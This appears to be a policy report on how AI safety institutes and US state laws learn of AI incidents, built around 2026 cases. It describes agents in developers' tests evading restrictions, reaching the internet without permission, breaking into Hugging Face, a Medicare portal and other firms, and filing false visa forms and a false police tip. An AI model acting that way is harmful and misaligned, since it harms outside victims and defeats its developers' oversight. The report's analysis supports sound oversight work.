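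The American center has begun research in this area. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), it signed an agreement in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analysing data across organisations without handing the data over. The two organisations plan to use OpenMined's infrastructure, including its PySyft program, to run evaluations when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards and ways of measuring effects such as productivity gains. The announcement gives no results and does not mention queries on developers' usage logs, so the project is best understood as groundwork.

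Even a total can reveal something about one person. If an institute asks for the number of flagged accounts in a town, and then for the same number excluding one account, the difference shows whether the filters flagged that account. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer, large enough to hide any one account's contribution but small enough to leave a large total almost unchanged.

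The following calculation is illustrative and does not describe current practice. Suppose a developer has flagged 400 accounts and counts each once, so adding or removing one account changes the total by at most 1. The developer adds noise to the total from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and more privacy.

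At ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of √2 times that, or about 2.8. The chance that the noise exceeds a size *t* in either direction is e^(−t/2), so 95% of the time it is smaller than about 6, and the institute would receive a figure between roughly 394 and 406. In return, including or excluding any one account changes the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the institute can infer very little about that account from the answer.

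An error of 2.8 hardly matters in a count of 400, but it is almost as large as a count of 3. The method therefore suits common kinds of misuse better than rare, severe ones. Each further answer also weakens the protection. If the institute asked the same question ten times and the developer added fresh noise each time, the institute could average the answers and cut the standard deviation to about 0.9. The developer would have to limit the total number of queries or add more noise to each answer.

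Differential privacy protects users, but it doesn't ensure that the count is accurate. The institute still depends on the developer to run the program on complete logs, and the count includes only what the developer's filters caught. The institute could partly check the count by opening test accounts, making prohibited requests and seeing whether the total rises. It would need perhaps 20 accounts, because the noise in this example could produce a rise of two or three by chance. Differential privacy also doesn't protect commercial secrets, since noise of this size would still reveal that a company had flagged about 400 accounts.

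### What UK AISI learned from public data

UK AISI has also studied agent use without asking any developer for its logs. To send an email or move money, an agent needs a tool, which is software that lets it act on another system. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Programmers publish packages of these tools, called MCP servers, on public websites, where anyone can count them.

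Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a registry of these packages, and found 73,338 possible servers. He removed duplicates and entries that nobody had endorsed, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to keep only working servers with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. He then used the model to sort the tools by what they let an agent do and the kind of work they support. People with degrees in machine learning classified samples independently, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perceiving, reasoning or acting.

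To estimate use, Stein took monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software. The main results cover November 2024 to February 2026:

- Tools for taking action, such as editing files or controlling a browser, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the study, puts the starting figure at 24%.)
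- Tools that work in open settings, such as the whole web, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads.
- Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads.
- The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The growth in payment tools helps explain why the institute did this work with the Bank of England. Financial authorities want early warning if agents begin to move large sums, especially in cryptocurrencies, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse. Public tools can provide that warning because they can appear before AI companies release their own. For example, a programmer published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

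But download counts don't measure use directly. A company might install a tool once and call it a million times, or install it on new machines every day and never call it. The counts also omit copies that companies store internally, tools that run remotely, and tools already built into a product such as Claude. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers, about 20%, to download figures, and he had to assume that someone who installs a server uses every tool on it equally.

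The totals depend heavily on a few popular packages. On NPM, 13 servers account for 79% of the downloads, so misclassifying a few of them could change the trends. The sample also leans towards programmers. Computing and mathematical work makes up 92% of tool downloads in the study but only 52% of use through Claude's programming interface. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests public downloads are a poor guide to what agents do across the economy.

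Public data also doesn't show why someone used a tool. A browser tool's download count is the same whether people use it to book train tickets or download malware. The data also excludes private tools inside banks or hospitals, where a mistake might be most serious. Stein expects the method to become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, and to stop working if agents write their own tools when they need them.

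The study is probably most useful for deciding what to ask developers, though they still decide whether to answer. If payment tools are becoming more common, an institute can ask a developer how often its agents make payments, how large the payments are and what human approval they get, instead of asking for "usage data" in general. Stein proposes using tool trends in this way to direct interviews and requests for usage data.

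### Use inside the company

User complaints, outside testing, press coverage and public download counts provide information about released models, but not about models that only a company's staff can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more freedom. Staff may use versions that comply with any request. A company may also let a model change its code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which it would never allow a customer's chatbot to do.

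Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a federal bill, and found three gaps, one of which is that the rules leave unclear which internal uses they cover. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use. The Act therefore might or might not cover a model that writes a company's code while engineers are still improving it. California's law expressly covers internal use and requires developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but it does not define "extensively".

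Another gap is that internal models can change continuously, while the rules mostly rely on assessments at fixed moments. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, even though no single change was large. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the two state laws, the company largely decides whether a change is big enough to require a new assessment or disclosure.

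A regulator may still not know that an internal model exists. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy ask for a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would already have to know which company to ask. Registration, which New York requires, would give them the names of companies but not of their internal systems. In the EU, a developer must write a detailed report on a model's capabilities when it places the model on the market. If the model stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the developer's safety procedures.

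California goes further than most jurisdictions by requiring regular reports on internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer may set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing (section 22757.12(d)). Kwon and Casper call the summaries quarterly, which describes only the default schedule. New York's law has a nearly identical requirement for summaries. California separately requires developers to report incidents, including those that involve internal use.

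These summaries contain the company's judgement of the risk rather than data on use. The developer does not have to hand over its test results, methods or logs, and the law gives the office no independent way to check the summary. The statute also does not require specific figures, such as how many agents are at work inside the company or what they can change without a person's approval. A company could therefore send every summary on time without the state being able to tell whether the company's internal use had doubled.

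Developers have legitimate reasons to resist fuller disclosure. Details of internal use could reveal how a company trains its next model, and a leak could help competitors or thieves. A very broad rule might also require companies to report every small experiment. Kwon and Casper reply that other industries let officials check sensitive work in confidence. American nuclear plants, for example, have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. Inspecting an AI company would be harder in one respect, because it can copy, alter and recombine its models far more easily than anyone can rebuild a reactor.

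Even the summaries go to California's emergency office, not to a safety institute. State officials may pass them to the federal government, but the law does not require it, and the American center has no right to see them.

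## How incidents are noticed, reported and lost

Before a safety institute learns of an incident, someone has to notice it, trace it to an AI model, judge it worth reporting and file a report. Whoever receives the report then has to pass it to people who can analyse it. An incident can be lost at any of these stages, and each one takes time.

### The Medicare breach, stage by stage

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that gives researchers figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed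 the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case that the Australian government later released.

Services Australia, which runs the Medicare web portal, seems to have learned of the June breach only from OpenAI. OpenAI had found it by 12 August, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without the July attack, the June breach might never have been discovered.

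Tracing the breach to a model was straightforward because OpenAI held the records of its agent's actions, but about four more weeks passed before the company told Services Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was justified, because an immediate alert about every site the review turned up would have included three false alarms. These were three other Australian websites, and the deputy prime minister later described the contact with them as "entirely normal".

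OpenAI emailed its report to an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public, where it arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September. Staff checked the inbox, which tended to attract hoaxes, once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. They found the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking the reported flaw on Monday. The agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

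The institute therefore learned of the breach about 93 days after it happened. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, 55 of those days passed before the discovery, 29 between the discovery and the company's email, and nine inside the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell his government. But a rule requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have saved only 26 of the 93 days. To shorten the longest delay, OpenAI would have had to look for such events sooner.

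Victims who are notified late can also lose evidence. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga says organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. Services Australia began its checks 87 days after the breach. If it had a 90-day limit, it had three days left to save its own record of what the agent did before it would have had to depend on OpenAI's.

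### Who noticed first

Hugging Face was unusual because it noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI, the model's developer, did. Its staff had stopped the attack and begun to reconstruct it by the time OpenAI got in touch, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. But they could not tell from their logs, which recorded more than 17,000 actions, whose model was responsible. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but still did not know whose model it was when it announced the attack on 16 July (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on their own systems on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. A full account needed both Hugging Face's evidence of the effects and OpenAI's evidence of the cause.

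OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages in a way nobody had intended and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After another alert on 5 July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the agents' messages, according to a technical report by OpenAI.

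Anthropic has disclosed several cases of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and that it found the models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In July one of its models sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that another model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when a practice version failed to load, but doesn't say when Anthropic discovered them. Google's case is the least documented. TechRadar's article mentions only that the company took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

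| Case (all 2026) | Event | Noticed first by | Date noticed | Those affected told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic | Late July | By 30 July | Not given | 30 July |
| Three companies breached by Google's Gemini | May | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | About four months later |
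| False visa forms, Anthropic | May and August | Anthropic | Not given | Not given | State Department, date not given | October |
| Medicare portal, OpenAI | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September; AI Safety Institute about 19 September | Late September |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July; by OpenAI, 19 July | 20 July | Police by 16 July, from Hugging Face; EU authorities, from OpenAI, date not given | 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July |
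| False tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic | 18 July | Anthropic | 28 September | 7 October | Police, 7 October; White House, date not given | 9 October |

Hugging Face is the only affected organisation known to have noticed an incident before the developer did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that two of the three organisations Anthropic's models breached had detected nothing when the company contacted them. Anthropic could not reach the third. Philadelphia's website had marked the false tip as spam, which protected the investigators but also meant that none of them saw it. The police objected to a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and nine more to report it.

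Developers probably notice incidents first less often than the table suggests. If a victim detects an intrusion but blames human criminals, the case never appears in a list of AI incidents. Hugging Face recognised its attacker as an AI agent, but a less expert victim might not have.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard companies look. Anthropic found three breaches in its 141,006 runs, then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found a fourth, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. METR is now investigating the fourth as well, SecurityWeek reported. The resulting rates, one in 47,000 and one in 120 million, are not comparable, because the first review covered runs in which a breach was possible and the wider search presumably added many in which it was not.

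It is also unclear whether anyone was watching at the time. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic whether its staff, or those of its testing partner Irregular, had seen anything odd before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office complained that Anthropic had not answered the first question in August.

### How the losses multiply

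Suppose that AI agents cause 100 incidents in a year. All the figures in this example are invented.

- Someone notices 60% of the incidents, which leaves 60.
- Half of those meet the legal definition of a reportable incident, which leaves 30.
- Companies file reports on 80% of the reportable ones, which leaves 24.
- The agencies that receive the reports pass 70% of them to the safety institute, which leaves about 17.

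The institute hears about only one incident in six, even though none of these rates looks disastrous. Because the rates multiply, improving the weakest stage helps most. If every noticed incident were reportable, the institute would receive about 34 reports. If companies instead filed every report they owed, it would receive 21. The example also assumes that people can always tell which incidents involve AI. If they could tell for only three-quarters of the incidents they noticed, the number of reports would fall from 17 to about 13.

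Those 17 would also be a skewed sample. Suppose 10 of the original 100 incidents were severe, and 7 of them reached the institute along with 10 minor ones. Severe incidents would make up 41% of the institute's files but only 10% of all incidents. The institute would have records of most of the severe incidents but only 10 of the 90 minor ones, some of which might have warned of the severe ones.

Trends in incident reports can also mislead, as can trends in counts of banned accounts. If companies improved their monitoring and noticed 90% of incidents instead of 60%, the institute would receive about 25 reports instead of 17, even though agents were no more dangerous.

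### Estimating what nobody reported

An institute can sometimes estimate how many incidents it has missed by comparing two independent lists of incidents. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. They mark and release one group of animals, then catch a second group and count how many are already marked.

Suppose that developers report 30 incidents, affected companies report 20, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. The developers' list contains 12 of the 20 incidents that the companies know about, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all incidents, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. In general,

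total ≈ (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ number on both lists = (30 × 20) ÷ 12 = 50.

The two lists together contain 38 different incidents (30 + 20 − 12). The estimated total is 50, so about 12 incidents are on neither list. With numbers this small, chance alone could make the estimate of 50 too high or too low by about 12.

The method works only if an incident's presence on one list makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other. AI incidents rarely meet that condition. Severe ones are more likely to appear on both lists, and publicity about one report prompts other people to file their own. If these effects raised the overlap from 12 to 18, the estimate would fall to about 33, even though the true total was still 50. The institute would think it had found nearly every incident. The estimate can also be too high. If companies saw no need to report an incident that the developer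 had already reported, the overlap might fall to 6 and the estimate would double to 100.

The institute also has to recognise when two reports describe the same event. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal happened on 18 June by American time and 19 June by Australian time, so software that matched incidents by date would count it twice. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could be one incident or 20, depending on who recorded them. The institute would need shared rules for dates and counting before the method could produce a useful figure.

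Aviation is an example of good incident reporting coverage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that the US Federal Aviation Administration received reports of 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. Still, about 9% of strikes went unreported, although a bird hitting an aircraft is hard to miss. By contrast, when an AI agent fills in a government form, the recipient may see nothing odd.

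### Designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices:

- whether its goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, rights or security incidents
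- how far a danger must have developed, from a flaw in a system, through exposure to conditions in which it could cause harm, to a near miss or actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or unknown
- whether the recipient shares the information, publishes it, audits the company or takes regulatory action

A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A company that expects a fine will volunteer less, so a system designed to assign blame tends to be poor for learning from incidents. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to do both, and suggest that governments may need separate ones. UK AISI has an advantage over a regulator because it can't punish anyone, so a company has less to fear from talking to it. But that also means it can't do much about a company that stays silent, and it could lose its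 advantage if it passed what it heard to a regulator.

Their point about who submits reports fits the 2026 cases well. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians, because each group sees different things. Knowledge about pesticides is even more scattered, and American reporting involves farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several federal agencies. In AI, a system open only to developers would have missed Hugging Face's early account, while one open only to victims would have missed the Medicare breach. If there are several channels, though, someone has to combine the reports.

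In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University make a broader case for what other industries call adverse event reporting, in which a government body collects reports of harmful or unexpected events in a standard form. They argue that legislators are trying to regulate risks they can't yet measure, while the companies that know more have little reason to tell them. Reports would help governments see which harms are real, and might also show that existing agencies have the powers to deal with some of them. The American medicines regulator, for example, can already order recalls.

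Their scheme would require a designer to decide which events to report, what to include, who reports, how quickly, who sees the information, and what penalties or protections apply. They recommend a legal duty only for narrowly defined, severe events, with voluntary reports for the rest. A broader duty could swamp the recipient with poor reports and make companies less willing to cooperate. The cost matters because public bodies have far less money than the companies. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic had raised $4 billion from Amazon alone. A related policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), argues that a government could start small and expand the system over time.

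The main weakness of this approach is that it is passive, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge in their definition. The recipient waits for people to report what they have noticed. But OpenAI and Anthropic found most of the 2026 cases by searching old records after Hugging Face raised the alarm. A reporting duty would have revealed these cases earlier only if it had also made the companies search. The proposal also focuses on systems after release, but the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches both happened during a developer's internal tests.

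### What GovAI would change

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published seven recommendations on 18 September 2026 in response to cases like these. This table uses examples from the year's incidents to show where each recommendation might have helped.

| Recommendation | Stage it would mainly repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Judging an event reportable | OpenAI's alert of 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach |
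| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Judging an event reportable | The Medicare breach, which occurred in an internal evaluation |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Analysing the report | Hugging Face, where outside investigators worked by agreement with OpenAI |
| Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent acted | Tracing the event to a model | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
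| Specify what data developers must preserve | Noticing and tracing | OpenAI found the June breach in stored records of past runs |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Filing the report | OpenAI faced a subpoena and a lawsuit over Hugging Face |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share lessons | Acting on the analysis | Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's case became public |

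The reporting definitions are a sensible place to start. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but that Californian officials considered it below the threshold in their state's law. In the invented example of 100 incidents, raising the reportable share from 50% to 80% would increase the number reaching the institute from 17 to about 27.

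However, more near-miss reports would mean more work, and many would describe harmless behaviour. Gailmard and colleagues would probably leave most of these reports voluntary. The evidence from June supports GovAI's stricter view in at least some cases. OpenAI's staff could have told someone outside the company about the alert, but they did not think it serious enough to stop the test. A workable rule might require reports of specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet when its operator had blocked access, regardless of how serious staff thought they were.

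The seven recommendations would leave two of the worst delays in place. None of them requires developers to search regularly for incidents they have missed, although better records would make such searches easier. They also do not address how a report gets from the agency that first receives it to the institute that could analyse it. Australia could have saved several days by giving developers a named contact who was on duty at weekends and was instructed to copy in the AI Safety Institute.

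### Safe harbours and negligence

A company's frank incident report may be used as evidence against it. As Hoefer points out, an account of what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it would be as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI conceded in its report on the Hugging Face incident that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the week the report came out, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. A nonprofit also sued the company over the incident. OpenAI called that lawsuit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

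A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from certain legal consequences if they meet its conditions, such as reporting promptly and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that regulators protect developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests a deposit that developers would gradually get back if they took part in good faith. This would reward participation without granting immunity, although a very rich company might accept losing the deposit.

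The objection to a safe harbour is that it could shield negligence. OpenAI's staff saw an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. That may have been reasonable given what they knew, but a court might find it careless. If the company could gain immunity by filing a report afterwards, no court would decide the question, and Hugging Face could lose any claim for the cost of rebuilding its systems. Developers would also have less reason to prevent breaches.

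The strength of this objection depends on what the rule protects. Blanket immunity for any incident that a company reports would be very hard to defend. A narrower rule could stop prosecutors and plaintiffs from using the report itself in court, while leaving them free to obtain the original logs, question the staff and prove their case from those. Hugging Face could still sue under that rule. But investigators could still learn from a frank report where to look, even if they couldn't quote it, so some lawyers would still advise their clients to write as little as possible.

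It is also uncertain how much legal protection developers need. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts in 2026 despite legal risk, so public pressure can produce some candour without a safe harbour. But Hugging Face had already announced the July attack, which gave both companies reason to expect close attention. Legal risk probably matters more when nobody outside the company knows about an incident, and outsiders cannot count the reports that companies decided not to write in those cases.

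Near misses are therefore the best place to try a safe harbour. Nobody has been harmed, so the rule takes no claim away from a victim, and outsiders are unlikely to learn about the event unless the company reports it. The protection could lapse if a company reported late, hid relevant facts or failed to fix a flaw it had already reported. Someone would have to check whether the safe harbour worked. A rise in reports would be weak evidence, since better monitoring could have the same effect. A better test would be to take events that outside evaluators or affected companies had discovered independently and measure how many the developer had already reported.

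## Incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents to state officials. California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed its predecessor, a bill on frontier models, in 2024 and then convened a working group to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as the stricter of the two.

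Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so of the three states' laws, only California's was in force when the incidents of 2026 happened.

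### What the three laws require

This table compares the reporting duties in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
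| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
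| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Same | Same, though only the reporting form, and not the duty itself, mentions internal use |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
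| State's first annual report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Under all three laws, a frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer has to report, but only large ones face penalties for failing to do so. A $1 million fine is just 0.2% of the $500 million threshold, and many large developers earn far more.

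Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws similar enough to create a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their models in all three states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, puts more weight on the differences, especially New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. That deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025). From 2027, a company that offers the same model nationwide will have to meet the shorter deadline.

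When a reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. California gives a company 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", and the company could argue that it has not discovered one until it has established that the event meets the legal definition. The investigation might take weeks before the 15 days begin. Illinois largely avoids this problem by starting the period when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. New York lists both a formal determination and a reasonable belief as starting points, but does not specify which applies if they fall on different days.

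### Which incidents count

All three laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. An event qualifies if it fits any one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
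- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

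The definition leaves out some serious events. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft. On the most natural reading, it would also not have to report that a terrorist had used the model's advice to kill 40 people, as long as the company still had control of the model and the weights were secure. The 24-hour deadline does not add any events, because it applies only to incidents that already meet the definition.

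The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 uses a slightly broader definition, which also counts the theft of weights if it leads to property damage. This definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and does not add to what the company has to report.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The breach could therefore qualify as a reportable incident only as deception of the developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary first written for the legal publication Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine whether it did. They divide the definition into three required elements.

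The first question is whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had bypassed the company's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which looks like cheating. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The unplanned messages and internet use that OpenAI's staff saw in late May make it easier to argue that the agents subverted the company's controls, but an agent can break a rule without hiding it. To settle the question, someone would have to read the agents' transcripts and decide what counts as deception by a machine.

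The next element requires that the breach took place outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour. The breach happened during a test of how well the agents could solve hacking tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed that test to provoke an attack on a real company. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluator METR, likewise read the exception as covering tests meant to bring out deceptive behaviour. A hacking test would not fall under the exception, so this element was probably met.

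Arnold and Llerena think the remaining element, a material increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. They accept that an agent able to hack on its own could do more damage, but point out that most improvements in AI models also increase the damage they could do. An incident with limited financial harm and no injuries is also far less severe than one that kills more than 50 people.

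A regulator could reply that the breach involved two of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of the developer's control. If agents do both without instruction, that is some evidence that they could do so on a much larger scale. The disagreement is partly about the baseline, because the breach demonstrated a large increase in risk if experts had not believed that the models could do this, and no increase if they had.

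Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law "arguably" did not require a report. Californian officials were firmer, and considered the event below the threshold, according to GovAI. The law's wording makes their decision easy to defend, since every element must be met and each is open to dispute. But the decision means that the only state reporting law then in force did not require a report when an unreleased model escaped its test environment and attacked another company.

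The other known incidents of 2026 fit the definition even less well. The OpenAI agent broke into a government website, Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Based on the public facts, neither model deceived its own developer to escape the developer's controls. A model can therefore deceive or hack anyone other than its developer without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody is injured and the damage stays below the catastrophic threshold.

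### Why the definition produces few reports

Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Officials need incident reports to learn whether a model behaved deceptively and whether the danger has grown, but the company has to report only if it already knows the answers.

Suppose that three days after an incident, a company's lawyers think each of the three elements has a 70% chance of being met. If the elements are independent, the chance that all of them are met is 0.7³, or about 34%. The lawyers could fairly advise the company that it does not yet have a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred, even though each element is more likely than not. Under a rule that required a report if any one element was met, the chance would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. (The percentages are invented, and in practice the elements would be related, which would bring the two results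 closer together.)

Further investigation might resolve the uncertainty, but the company decides how far to investigate. If it finds deception, it has to report it, but if it only fixes the broken test environment, it may never learn enough to trigger the duty. This gives companies an incentive to stop investigating early, though a weak one, because most want to know why their models misbehave.

Enforcement is difficult for the same reason. To fine a company for failing to report, the attorney general would have to show that the event met the definition, and most of the evidence would be in the company's own records. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest judgement that the agents were not being deceptive would probably be exempt.

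Members of the public can also file reports, which could help when a victim notices an incident before the developer does. However, people filing reports are asked to explain why the event qualifies, which victims are unlikely to know. For example, Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it, so it would have struggled to explain how that model had deceived its developer.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they do not have to wait for an incident. This could bring officials information that the company has no duty to report, but only if an employee is willing to risk their career.

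### What happens to a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer. It may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Illinois has almost the same rule. New York gives its office wider discretion to share information with "other governmental entities", and expressly allows it to share the summaries of risk from internal use.

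All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so a journalist or researcher cannot obtain them by request. Instead, each state will send its governor and legislature an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents its officials have reviewed. None of the laws expressly requires the state to publish this annual report.

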